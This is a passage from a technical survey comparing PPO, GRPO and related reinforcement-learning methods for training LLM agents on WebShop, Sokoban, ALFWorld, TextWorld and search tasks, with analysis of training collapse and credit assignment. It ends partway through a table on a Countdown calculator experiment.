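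## WebShop, Sokoban and ALFWorld: PPO's critic against GRPO's group average

On AppWorld, Chen and colleagues gave PPO a small critic that had to work from a representation not trained for the purpose. Li and colleagues gave PPO a better chance in *Turn-PPO*. Their critic started as a pre-trained language model with a new output layer, and they tuned its learning rate separately. They compared GRPO with token-level and turn-level PPO. The average rewards were:

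| Environment | Model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-level PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking off | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking on | Crash | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Crash | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Crash | 2.90 | 3.74 |

GRPO scored about the same as token-level PPO in the settings where it kept training. The critic helped in the other three settings, where GRPO's reward collapsed and PPO's did not. Turn-level PPO has the best score in every row, but its lead on WebShop is at most 0.03, and Li and colleagues report one figure per setting with no error bars.

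The Sokoban rewards use a different scale. Li and colleagues built on the code of *RAGEN*, which gives 10 for solving a puzzle and 1 for getting a box onto its target, and subtracts 0.1 for each action. If they kept those rewards, an average of 3.74 means the agent solved roughly 40% of the puzzles, and 2.90 means roughly a third.

The Sokoban comparison is also fairer, because both methods made 16 attempts at each of 32 puzzles. In each round on WebShop, GRPO made 16 attempts at each of 16 instructions, while PPO made one attempt at each of 256, so PPO saw far more instructions.

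In its "thinking" mode, Qwen3 writes out long reasoning before it acts. PPO reached 0.55 with this mode on, while GRPO reached 0.78 with it off. Turning the mode off helped this model more than changing the algorithm did.

### Three repairs that did not stop the crash

Li and colleagues tried three changes to GRPO in the setting where it crashed most often, WebShop with thinking on:

- **No division by the standard deviation.** They suspected that normalised rewards made the advantages fluctuate too much. Training still crashed.
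- **No KL penalty.** Long reasoning takes the model far from the reference policy, so the penalty might have been holding back useful learning. Removing it made almost no difference.
- **More varied batches.** They kept the total number of attempts fixed but used more instructions with fewer attempts at each. The crash came later, and performance did not improve.

They conclude that GRPO itself is at fault and offer two explanations. One is that GRPO gives every turn of an attempt the same advantage, although some turns are much harder than others, so the model over-trains on the easy ones. The other is that an average over a few attempts is a noisy baseline, especially when the environment also adds variation.

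None of the three repairs tests the explanation about equal advantages, because all of them keep one advantage per attempt. The third repair's result counts against the explanation about noise, because fewer attempts per instruction make the group average noisier, which should have made the crash come sooner. It does not refute that explanation, since the extra variety may have outweighed the extra noise. In runs that stayed stable, more attempts per instruction did improve GRPO's reward, so noise may limit how well GRPO learns without causing the crash.

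Switching from GRPO to PPO makes two changes at once, since the critic replaces the group average and predicts a new value at each step. A critic that predicted only from the starting state would separate the two changes, because it would remove the noise of small groups but still give the whole attempt one baseline.

#### What a group average cannot subtract

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives what GRPO's baseline leaves out. The group average estimates $V(s_0)$, the expected reward from the starting state. To judge an action at a later state $s_h$, the right baseline is the expected reward from $s_h$. When an environment gives rewards $r_1, r_2, \dots$ along the way, GRPO's advantage at that point is therefore off, on average, by

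$$\sum_{k<h} r_k + V(s_h) - V(s_0)$$

Suppose an agent earns 0.5 for completing the first half of a task, then makes a mistake and earns nothing more. If the group's average total is 0.3, GRPO gives the mistake an advantage of +0.2 before normalisation, because the agent's total includes the reward it earned before the mistake.

The paper describes this error as a bias that grows along the trajectory. The error distorts the estimate for each action, but it does not depend on what the agent does at $s_h$, so it cancels in the average update over many fresh attempts. It still adds noise to each update, and a batch of a few hundred attempts may be too small to average that noise out. An accurate critic removes the noise by subtracting $V(s_h)$ directly.

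### One advantage per turn

In turn-level PPO, the critic predicts the return once per turn, at the last token of the environment's reply, just before the model writes. The temporal-difference error for a turn is therefore any reward from that turn plus the discounted next prediction, minus the current prediction.

Li and colleagues got the best results with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$ per turn. With the invented critic predictions for the hoodie purchase, these settings give the clumsy search an advantage of +0.20, compared with +0.30 at $\lambda = 1$. The advantage is smaller because the later recovery in the critic's prediction now has less weight than the fall after the search.

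These values would not work if applied per token. A discount of 0.99 would leave the early turns with almost no credit for later rewards. The effect of $\lambda = 0.9$ would be even stronger, because a change in the critic's prediction 50 tokens later would count for only 0.5% of its size. If a new page changed the prediction, that change would barely affect the training signal at the start of the output that led to the page. Li and colleagues report that values even slightly below 1 made token-level training diverge.

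Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured a milder version of the effect. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with token-level PPO on TextWorld, a text adventure game. Lowering $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.99 reduced success from 78% to 66%, with all other settings the same. Commands in this game are short, such as "open type J chest". If the model writes 100 tokens in an attempt, the first token still receives about 37% of the final reward with $\gamma$ = 0.99.

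### How runs collapse

Li and colleagues tell us that GRPO crashed but not much about what the model was doing at the time. Wang and colleagues examined this in *RAGEN*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on three small games and Qwen2.5-3B on WebShop, with PPO and GRPO. Besides Sokoban, the games were:

- **Bandit**, a single choice between two named options. One always pays 0.15, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.25.
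- **Frozen Lake**, a walk across slippery ice to a goal. Each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and slips sideways otherwise.

PPO and GRPO both succeeded on WebShop. On Bandit and Sokoban, both improved at first and then collapsed, though PPO peaked higher and collapsed later. On Frozen Lake, GRPO was more stable than PPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that random moves make the value of a position hard to predict there, so errors in the critic destabilise PPO.

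This collapse is called an "Echo Trap". Early in training on Bandit, the model wrote varied guesses about what the names "Dragon" and "Phoenix" implied. By step 150 it wrote nearly the same sentence each time, saying it would choose Dragon. Dragon does pay more on average, so the repetition was not a mistake in itself, but a model that always writes the same thing generates nothing new to learn from. Bandit has only one turn, so this collapse cannot come from anything specific to multi-turn tasks.

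The spread of rewards among attempts at the same task sometimes fell before a run collapsed. In PPO's Frozen Lake run, it fell sharply at step 40, while the average reward held up until step 90. In PPO's Sokoban run, however, both fell together near step 10, so the spread gave no early warning. Runs rarely recovered after the size of the gradient suddenly jumped.

#### Training only on tasks with mixed results

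Wang and colleagues' remedy, StarPO-S, trains only on the tasks in each batch whose rewards have the highest standard deviation. By default it keeps a quarter of them, which is two of the eight tasks in a batch, with 16 attempts at each. StarPO-S also drops the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets good actions gain more probability in each round.

With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the tasks delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it during the run. GRPO benefited less. A likely reason is that GRPO already ignores groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, while PPO still updates on them using advantages that depend on the critic's errors. If all 16 attempts at a puzzle earn 0 and the critic's predictions vary between 0.1 and −0.1, PPO rewards and penalises actions at random.

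Filtering made little difference on WebShop, where rewards already varied widely. It also adds work for PPO, which must now attempt each task several times to measure how much the rewards vary.

The agents in these experiments were weak. StarPO-S reached 20.3% on Sokoban, while supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 solutions from a search program reached 74.6%. On Frozen Lake, where an agent cannot follow any plan exactly, StarPO-S reached 21.8% and supervised fine-tuning 23%.

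### Comparing actions taken from the same state

A critic is not the only way to give different turns different advantages. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use the fact that several attempts at a task often pass through the same state, such as the same page of search results. Their method, GiGPO, works as follows:

1. Make eight attempts at the task and calculate an advantage for each whole attempt, as GRPO does.
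2. Find every state that occurs more than once, whether in different attempts or within one.
3. For each action taken from that state, calculate the discounted reward that followed, with $\gamma = 0.95$ per turn.
4. Compare these rewards with their average to get a second advantage for each action.
5. Add the two advantages together.

For example, suppose one shopping attempt clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it, for a reward of 10. Another attempt clicks "next page" and fails. The results page then occurs three times:

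| Action on the results page | Discounted reward | Advantage from this state |
|---|---|---|
| Click the right item | 9.50 | +0.81 |
| Click the wrong item, later go back | 8.57 | +0.60 |
| Click "next page" and fail | 0 | −1.41 |

GRPO would give both clicks in the successful attempt the same advantage. GiGPO gives the right click a higher advantage, but only because the discount slightly lowers the return after a detour. The wrong click still becomes more likely because it led to a much higher return than giving up on the page.

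Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with PPO, RLOO, GRPO and GiGPO. These are the percentages of tasks completed, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 ± 3.1 | 51.5 ± 2.9 | 80.4 ± 2.7 | 68.7 ± 5.1 |
| RLOO | 69.7 ± 2.5 | 52.1 ± 6.7 | 75.5 ± 4.6 | 65.7 ± 4.0 |
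| GRPO | 72.8 ± 3.6 | 56.8 ± 3.8 | 77.6 ± 5.2 | 66.1 ± 3.7 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 ± 1.7 | 65.0 ± 3.2 | 90.8 ± 1.3 | 72.8 ± 3.2 |
| GiGPO, not divided by standard deviation | 86.1 ± 4.7 | 67.4 ± 4.5 | 90.2 ± 2.3 | 75.2 ± 3.8 |

The order of PPO and GRPO changes with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, the results favour GRPO, at least on ALFWorld, where it leads by 18 points. Its lead on WebShop is 5 points. At 7 billion, PPO leads by about 3 points on each, but that is within the variation between runs, so neither method is clearly better.

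GiGPO outperforms both PPO and GRPO at both model sizes. It keeps GRPO's groups and adds only the comparison between actions, so this result is much stronger evidence than Li and colleagues had that giving every turn the same advantage limits GRPO's performance. Removing GiGPO's second advantage lowered its scores, most of all on the harder tasks. GRPO did not crash in these experiments, so they do not show that equal advantages cause crashes.

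*Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison between GRPO and GiGPO with the 1.5B model. GRPO completed 75.8% of ALFWorld tasks and 56.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 85.5% and 67.6% for GiGPO. The paper copied its PPO and RLOO figures from earlier reports, so PPO's low score on ALFWorld still comes from one team's runs.

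Fan and Liu also point to a weakness in matching states only by what the agent currently sees. Two agents on the same page may have taken different steps to get there, so the same click may be better for one than for the other. Requiring the recent history to match as well makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves 33.7% of WebShop steps and 44.5% of ALFWorld steps without a useful comparison. Their method, ProGPO, adds credit for moving to a state from which other attempts did better. This credit is PPO's one-step surprise, calculated with averages over past attempts instead of the critic's predictions. ProGPO reached 90.1% on ALFWorld and 71.5% on WebShop.

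### Deductions for invalid actions

Feng and colleagues give a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure, and deduct 0.1 when the agent produces an invalid action. The deduction is only 1% of the reward for success, but how much it matters depends on the results of the other attempts in the group.

Take eight attempts with four successes and four failures. The standard deviation is 5, so one invalid action changes an attempt's advantage by about 0.02. Now suppose all eight attempts fail and one of them contains a single invalid action. If the deduction goes into the attempt's total reward, GRPO calculates:

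| Attempt | Reward | Advantage, divided by standard deviation | Advantage, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure with an invalid action | −0.1 | −2.65 | −0.0875 |
| Seven other failures | 0 | +0.38 | +0.0125 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the attempt with the invalid action the same penalty as a single failure in a group with seven successes. The other seven attempts become more probable, although they also failed. Without the division, the deduction keeps its intended size.

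This can be useful early in training, when the agent has to learn which commands exist before it can complete anything. But it also reinforces whatever else the seven failed attempts did. GiGPO reduces this problem a little because it compares actions taken in the same state, so it can penalise the invalid action itself.

Sokoban's penalty of 0.1 per action has a similar effect. Suppose 16 attempts at a puzzle all fail, 15 of them after ten actions and one after nine. The shorter failure scores −0.9 and the rest score −1.0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the shorter failure an advantage of +3.87, the same as a single success among 15 equal failures would get. GRPO would then train the agent to fail in fewer actions. This might contribute to GRPO's crashes on Sokoban, but Li and colleagues tested training without the division only on WebShop.

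### TextWorld: a large lead for PPO

In TextWorld, Wang and Ammanabrolu found almost the opposite of Feng and colleagues' result for small models. They compared PPO, RLOO and GRPO on two kinds of quest, with a reward only for completing the quest. The easy quests have two rooms, three objects and a four-step solution, and the hard ones have double those numbers. The success rates on 100 test games were:

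| Quest and model | Untrained | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15% | 88% | 51% | 18% |
| Hard, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1% | 59% | 0% | 2% |
| Easy, Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 98% | 97% | 79% |
| Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 28% | 72% | 47% | 36% |

They also ran Reinforce++, another method without a critic, which did about as badly as GRPO.

PPO's lead is largest with the small model, but Feng and colleagues found that GRPO did better at that size. The two studies agree only that the gap between PPO and GRPO is smaller at 7 billion parameters.

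The lack of a critic cannot fully explain GRPO's low scores, because RLOO also has no critic and scored much higher in three of the four rows. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that "biased" methods such as PPO and GRPO outperform RLOO, but their table supports this only for PPO.

PPO also had an advantage in tuning. Wang and Ammanabrolu searched for good PPO settings on the easy quests with the 1.5B model, the same setup as the first row of the comparison, and describe no such search for the other methods. The settings made a large difference. Even among the eight best combinations, success after 30 passes over the training games ranged from 43% to 90%.

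#### More frequent rewards

The lead also depended on how often the game gave rewards. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 29%, Wang and Ammanabrolu varied the number of steps between rewards:

| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 41% | 35% |
| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 55% |

RLOO gained 20 points as soon as rewards became more frequent. PPO gained nothing over the untrained model at the middle reward frequency but came out slightly ahead at the highest. This irregular pattern looks more like the result of an unstable run than a general rule about PPO and reward frequency.

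GRPO also benefited from more detailed rewards on SWE-Gym, a set of real programming tasks. Qwen3-8B stayed at about 4% when rewarded only for passing every test, but reached 22% when rewarded for the share of tests passed. Pu and colleagues had trained successfully on AppWorld with an all-or-nothing reward, but they used groups of 32 attempts, compared with four on SWE-Gym. At a success rate of 4%, about 15% of groups of four contain a success, compared with 73% of groups of 32.

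### Why the results disagree

PPO did better than GRPO on Sokoban and TextWorld, matched it on WebShop in most runs, and did worse on ALFWorld with a small model. PPO also did worse than GRPO in most comparisons on AppWorld. Several differences between the experiments might explain these mixed results.

As on AppWorld, the critic's learning rate does not explain the pattern. Li and colleagues found that it had to be five to ten times the policy's. They, Feng and colleagues, and Wang and Ammanabrolu all used a ratio of ten, but different methods performed best in their experiments.

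Randomness in the environment could explain *RAGEN*'s results, since PPO did better in Sokoban, which is predictable, and worse in Frozen Lake, where the ice is slippery. It does not explain why PPO's results differed between ALFWorld and TextWorld, on which ALFWorld is built. PPO won in only one of them, although Wang and Ammanabrolu treat both as deterministic. In theory, randomness should favour a good critic, which can subtract the effect of a lucky or unlucky reply from the environment before judging the next action. The Frozen Lake result suggests that such a critic may be too hard for a small model to learn.

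A strong starting point does not explain the pattern either. Wang and colleagues suggest that WebShop agents need no critic because they already earn high rewards before training, but GRPO raised Feng and colleagues' small model from 4% to 73% on ALFWorld.

The number of attempts per task and the strength of the KL penalty also varied:

| Experiment | GRPO attempts per task | KL coefficient | GRPO's result |
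|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 16 | 0.001 | Crashed in three of five settings |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | 0.001 | Collapsed on Bandit and Sokoban |
| Wang and Ammanabrolu | 4 | 0.001 | Barely improved the small model |
| Feng and colleagues | 8 | 0.01 | Stable, ahead of PPO at 1.5B |

Wang and Ammanabrolu list their GRPO settings only for the programming tasks. Small groups do not explain the crashes, since GRPO crashed with 16 attempts per task and was stable with eight. Pu and colleagues prefer large groups for a different reason, because few attempts give the agent few examples of itself making a mistake and recovering. This affects how much GRPO can learn more than whether it collapses.

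The KL coefficient matches the results better. GRPO did well in the one experiment with a KL penalty ten times as strong. Li and colleagues tried removing the penalty but not strengthening it. For PPO on TextWorld, raising the coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 increased success from 43% to 78% after 30 passes. The evidence is still thin, because the four experiments differ in many other ways and GRPO did slightly better with no penalty in Chen and colleagues' AppWorld runs.

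#### Token ratios and turn ratios

Li and colleagues' best method, turn-level PPO, uses one importance ratio per turn, while Chen and colleagues found that one ratio per token worked best. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Chen and colleagues changed only the ratio and kept the same advantages, whereas Li and colleagues also changed the critic's predictions and the discount. Turn-level PPO may therefore win because of its better advantages, despite its ratio. Testing turn-level advantages with token-level ratios would settle this, but Li and colleagues' comparison does not include that combination.

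Li and colleagues found that clipping stopped far more updates with turn-level ratios. They regard this as a safeguard against large changes, while Chen and colleagues saw it as an obstacle to learning. How much the choice of ratio matters depends on how far the policy moves between rounds of data collection. Li and colleagues made four updates per round, and Chen and colleagues made about seven. With a single update per round, every ratio is 1, so the choice makes no difference. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its LOOP agents with one update per round to save computing power.

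The ratio may also affect the critic indirectly. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares PPO with a method that corrects importance ratios at the turn level. Both train the critic to predict the final reward. Late in training, the turn-level method's critic explained more of the variation in rewards than PPO's critic did, with both a small model and a larger one. This might mean that turn-level updates lead the agent into situations whose outcomes are easier to predict. But each method had only one run at each model size, and each critic was judged on its own agent's attempts, so one critic may have had easier outcomes to predict.

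#### How much history the model sees

The way each attempt is presented to the model might also explain why GRPO crashed for Li and colleagues but not for Feng and colleagues. Li and colleagues used *RAGEN*'s code, which joins the whole attempt into one long text. Feng and colleagues give the model a fresh prompt at every step, with only the two most recent observations and actions and a list of the actions currently allowed, and they limit its output to 512 tokens. This leaves much less room for the long reasoning that accompanied Li and colleagues' worst crashes. Running GRPO on Sokoban with these short prompts, and separately with the stronger KL penalty, would show whether either is enough to prevent a crash without a critic.

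## Search agents: GRPO collapse and correct steps inside failed attempts

Search agents provide better evidence of what happens inside the model before GRPO crashes, because researchers have tracked the probability of the agents' correct actions throughout training. The crashes on WebShop and Sokoban left this unexplained.

Most of this evidence comes from the setup in *Search-R1*. The model gets a factual question, reasons in writing, and then either sends a query to a search engine or gives its answer. The engine returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the model can take up to four actions. In one example, the model has to say where the singer behind the perfume "Curious" was born. A model trained without search guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. The search agent looked up the perfume and found that it was Britney Spears's. It then looked up her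 birthplace, searched once more to check, and answered McComb, Mississippi.

The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so a good search gets no reward unless the final answer matches. The training questions come from Natural Questions, where one search is usually enough, and HotpotQA, which requires combining documents. The test score is the exact-match rate averaged over seven question sets.

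### PPO and GRPO before the collapse

*Search-R1* compares PPO and GRPO on two sizes of Qwen2.5, each in a "base" version that has only learned to predict text and an "instruct" version that has also learned to follow instructions. GRPO's reward rose faster, because PPO's critic needs time to become useful. After many steps, however, GRPO's reward collapsed and PPO's did not. The team saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and, if a run diverged, fell back on the last stable one. The average scores were:

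| Model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 0.303 | 0.312 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.325 | 0.336 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.431 | 0.350 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.385 | 0.396 |

GRPO leads in three of the four rows, but only by about 0.01, while PPO leads in the fourth by much more. Two thirds of GRPO's lead with 3B-Base comes from five extra correct answers on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions. PPO's benefit here is therefore mostly stability, since its runs don't have to be stopped at the right moment. GRPO's scores may be slightly too low, because its best point could have fallen between two checkpoints.

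A smaller experiment with 7B-Base varied the number of attempts per question. GRPO scored 0.350 with five attempts, 0.363 with three and 0.410 with one. With one attempt, there is no group to compare against, so GRPO becomes REINFORCE, an older method that in its plain form uses the reward as the advantage. A failed attempt then has an advantage of 0, so it has no effect on training. On this model, ignoring failures was more stable and more accurate than penalising them. In the mathematics experiments of Deng and colleagues, by contrast, removing the penalties slightly lowered the score.

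### How a correct search can lose probability

Those mathematics experiments had revealed "lazy" likelihood displacement, in which correct answers barely gain probability or lose it. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng and a partly different team looked for the same effect in search agents. They trained all four Qwen2.5 models with plain GRPO, and the reward dropped to zero within 300 steps in every run. They argue that displacement causes the collapse and that using tools makes it much worse.

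In one example, two attempts at the question "Who won the NRL grand final in 2015?" send nearly the same query and get mostly the same passages back. One answers "North Queensland Cowboys" and earns a reward of 1, while the other answers "North Queensland" and earns 0. GRPO then penalises the second attempt's search as heavily as its incomplete answer.

To find out how common this is, Deng and colleagues counted the first search in a failed attempt as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a successful attempt at the same question. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the share of failed attempts with a correct first search was low at the start of training and reached about 60% by step 140. *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure and estimates that 44% of the intermediate steps that GRPO penalised in Qwen2.5-7B were probably correct,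 with more of these wrongly penalised steps in early turns. Both measures may overcount, because a model sometimes answers correctly from memory after a useless search.

This overlap alone can't make a correct search less probable. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, so the advantages are +1 and −1, and every token counts equally. If all eight attempts send the same query, the updates cancel out and its probability stays the same. If all four successes but only two failures send it, the net update is +2. Penalties on shared steps can therefore cancel the reward for a good search, but they can't outweigh it unless failed attempts are weighted more heavily than successful ones.

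Deng and colleagues prove a theorem that identifies two conditions under which this happens:

- **The failed attempts are improbable.** As in the softmax example, penalising an unlikely token produces a larger gradient than penalising a likely one.
- **The failed attempts resemble the correct ones internally.** If the model's hidden vectors at two points in the text are similar, an update made at one point also changes the model's behaviour at the other.

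The theorem sums these harmful effects over every pair of tokens, and separately sums the helpful effects of other successful attempts. As the harmful sum grows relative to the helpful one, the correct action gains less probability and eventually starts to lose it. This is the multi-turn counterpart of the score that Razin and colleagues derived for DPO.

Attempts that begin with the same plan and query easily meet the second condition. Search results contribute to the first condition because, even with a loss mask, the model has to write after text unlike its own. On the first 50 training questions from Natural Questions, the probability of both the 3B and 7B instruct models' outputs fell with each additional round of search.

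In an extreme example from late in training, the model failed to name the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*. It wrote a long string of disconnected words before its first search, then answered "The first-person narrator". Each improbable word in that string added to the penalty.

#### Three phases

Deng and colleagues followed the log-probability of correct attempts through a training run and describe three phases:

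1. **Stagnation.** The reward rises, but correct attempts gain almost no probability.
2. **Steady decay.** From about step 60 to step 120, correct attempts slowly lose probability. The reward keeps rising and the gradients stay at their normal size.
3. **Acceleration.** After about step 120, the probability drops sharply and the gradients surge. The reward starts to fall shortly before the gradients explode, and the run does not recover.

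They call this a "death spiral". As correct outputs lose probability, the model produces more unlikely text, which leads to larger gradients and makes correct outputs even less likely. Output length and the number of searches changed little meanwhile, so longer attempts do not explain it.

The reward can rise while correct attempts become less probable, probably because a question has many correct attempts with different wording. Any particular attempt can become less likely while the total probability of success goes up. A modest decline is therefore not harmful in itself, but the reward does not show when the decline is about to accelerate. Deng and colleagues recommend tracking log-probabilities and entropy as well.

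To isolate the effect of GRPO's updates, they repeated the single-update test from their mathematics experiments, this time on the 3B-Instruct model at different stages of training. During the acceleration phase, the update made correct attempts less likely on more than half of the questions.

This is stronger evidence than the training curves, because the test measures log-probabilities just before and after one GRPO update. But the search test has no version without the penalties, and that comparison is what linked the effect to the failed answers in the mathematics experiments.

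The timing also fits their account. The first search was initially more probable than the second output, which follows unfamiliar passages. This reversed around step 110, when roughly half of the failed attempts began with a correct search.

### LLDS: stopping the fall directly

Deng and colleagues' remedy, LLDS, adds a term to the loss that discourages good attempts from losing probability. It applies to every attempt whose advantage is zero or positive. Let $\Delta_k$ be how far the log-probability of token $k$ has fallen since the model produced it. Each turn then contributes

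$$\mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_k \Delta_k > 0\Big]\; \sum_k \max(0, \Delta_k)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The trainer averages this over tokens and multiplies it by a constant $\lambda$, usually 0.2.

Suppose a turn has three tokens, and two of them fall by 0.3 and 0.1 while the third rises by 0.2. The turn as a whole has lost 0.2, so it contributes the sum of the two falls, 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If the third token had risen by 0.5, the turn would have gained probability overall and contributed nothing. Without this condition, LLDS did slightly worse, probably because it then restricts turns that are improving.

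GRPO scales each token's gradient by the importance ratio, so a good token that has lost half its probability gets only half the gradient to raise it again. The LLDS term helps because its gradient does not shrink this way.

With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, plain GRPO collapsed around step 200. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and setting it to 0.2 prevented it for at least 500 steps. LLDS raised the average score from 0.350 to 0.480 on 7B-Base, from 0.396 to 0.483 on 7B-Instruct and from 0.336 to 0.441 on 3B-Instruct.

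The gain on 3B-Base was smaller, from 0.312 to 0.360, because this model searched only once per question. When Deng and colleagues weakened the LLDS term on the final answer's tokens to discourage early answers, the model began to search more than twice per question and scored 0.440. Most of its improvement therefore came from searching more rather than from avoiding a collapse.

#### How much of the gain is real?

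Deng and colleagues copied the GRPO scores in these comparisons from *Search-R1*, which had used the last stable checkpoints. This is fairer to GRPO than scoring a collapsed model, but the gain also includes the effect of any other difference between the two teams' training.

One known difference is that Deng and colleagues cut the maximum number of turns in training from four to three. They say this favours the older results. But under their theory, fewer turns mean less unfamiliar text and so less displacement. Plain GRPO still collapsed in their runs, so the shorter limit can't explain why LLDS prevented the collapse, but it may have affected the scores.

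Wu and colleagues ran a fairer test, with the same questions and search engine for every method. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. With Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO collapsed at step 58 of 205 and scored 49.2, while LLDS did not collapse and scored 54.7. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO scored 44.8 and LLDS 49.5, and again only GRPO collapsed. LLDS produced no usable checkpoint on Qwen2.5-3B. These results support the claim that LLDS prevents collapse on some models, but the gain is about five points, smaller than the 9 to 13 in most of the original comparisons.

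Wu and colleagues also tested GiGPO, which had clearly beaten GRPO on WebShop and ALFWorld. It did not collapse, but it made only 1.28 searches per question and scored lower than GRPO.

### Other explanations

*Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the collapse to the importance ratios. In their GRPO run, the ratios stayed near 1 for a while and then dropped sharply, which left good tokens with almost no gradient to bring their probabilities back up. Their fix, SAPO, adds $0.1 \log \rho$ to the objective for each token in a successful attempt whose ratio $\rho$ has fallen below 1.

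SAPO's formula is almost the same as LLDS's. Because $-\log \rho$ equals $\Delta_k$, the only differences are that SAPO drops the condition on the whole turn and leaves out attempts with zero advantage. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, SAPO scored 0.442 and LLDS 0.441, although SAPO's training reward gave partial credit. Two different explanations led to almost the same fix, so we can't tell from its success which explanation is right.

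A third explanation is *training–inference mismatch*. Most teams generate attempts with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same token under the same weights. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) uses a setup in which the two programs agree exactly, and shows that small disagreements can cause collapse on their own. *Beyond Precision* (2026) adds that the mismatch changes during training and that smaller updates suppress it.

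Mismatch and displacement may reinforce each other. Killian (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, finds that the mismatch shifts a token's log-odds by an amount that hardly depends on how confident the model is. A shift of 0.1 changes a probability of 0.99 by 0.1%, but a probability of 0.01 by about 10%. So as displacement makes the model's text less probable, the same numerical error distorts the importance ratios more.

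*SimpleTIR* (2025) traces the collapse to unlikely tokens in models that solve mathematics problems by running code. Training was smooth when the model could write only one response, but collapsed with repeated gradient spikes when it could take several turns. The tool's output is unlike the model's training text, and after reading it the model began to write unlikely tokens itself. By the fourth turn its text was nonsense. *SimpleTIR* therefore discards attempts that contain a turn with neither working code nor an answer. In Wu and colleagues' search experiments, this filter only postponed the collapse, from step 58 to step 65 with Qwen2.5-7B and from step 40 to step 54 with Llama.

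Displacement also does not explain why entropy rises sharply before search agents collapse, since penalising an unlikely option in the softmax example concentrated probability on the likely ones. Wu and colleagues' account fits this rise better. They found that negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training. Failed attempts are mostly fluent text with a wrong answer, so the penalties keep pushing the model away from fluent text, and the rewards are too weak to counteract this. Tang and colleagues had seen garbled text for a similar reason when they trained a model on failures alone.

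#### Is PPO really immune?

Deng and colleagues object that neither mismatch nor unlikely tokens can explain why PPO stays stable with the same software and search results. This objection depends on PPO being stable, and PPO's record is mixed.

*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026) reran the *Search-R1* experiments and found that PPO also collapsed with the original prompt, which requires reasoning before every action. The model produced more and more empty reasoning sections until it stopped answering. With a prompt that let the model search and answer directly, PPO was stable, but GRPO still often collapsed. Even with the new prompt, PPO became unstable when the reward gave partial credit. The model again stopped answering, since no answer and a wrong answer both earned 0. Deducting 0.1 for failing to search or to answer fixed this and raised the score from 0.391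 to 0.429.

With the direct prompt and the exact-match reward, the scores were:

| Model | PPO | GRPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.297 | 0.315 | 0.328 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.422 | 0.433 | 0.437 |

GRPO scored slightly higher than PPO at both sizes despite its collapses. Its 0.433 is far above the 0.350 in *Search-R1*, so PPO's one large win there may have been due to an unlucky GRPO run or to the prompt. REINFORCE scored highest and was stable. It's unclear whether it achieved this by ignoring failures, because Xu and colleagues describe it in one place as having no baseline and in another as estimating one from five attempts.

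Other teams found GRPO better in more respects. In *R-Search* (2025), it learned faster than PPO and usually scored higher, especially with larger models and multi-hop questions. In *ReSeek* (2025), PPO often collapsed while GRPO remained stable. A good theory of collapse in search agents therefore has to explain why either method can fail, and displacement caused by group-based penalties can explain only GRPO's failures.

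### Collapse with a calculator

GRPO has also collapsed with a much simpler tool. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. To make 44 from 99, 11, 46 and 48, for example, one can calculate (99 − 11) / (48 − 46). The model could check its arithmetic with a calculator before answering. After supervised fine-tuning, Xu and Wang trained it with four methods that have no critic:

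| Training | Steps | Solved at first attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 35.8% | 73.7% |
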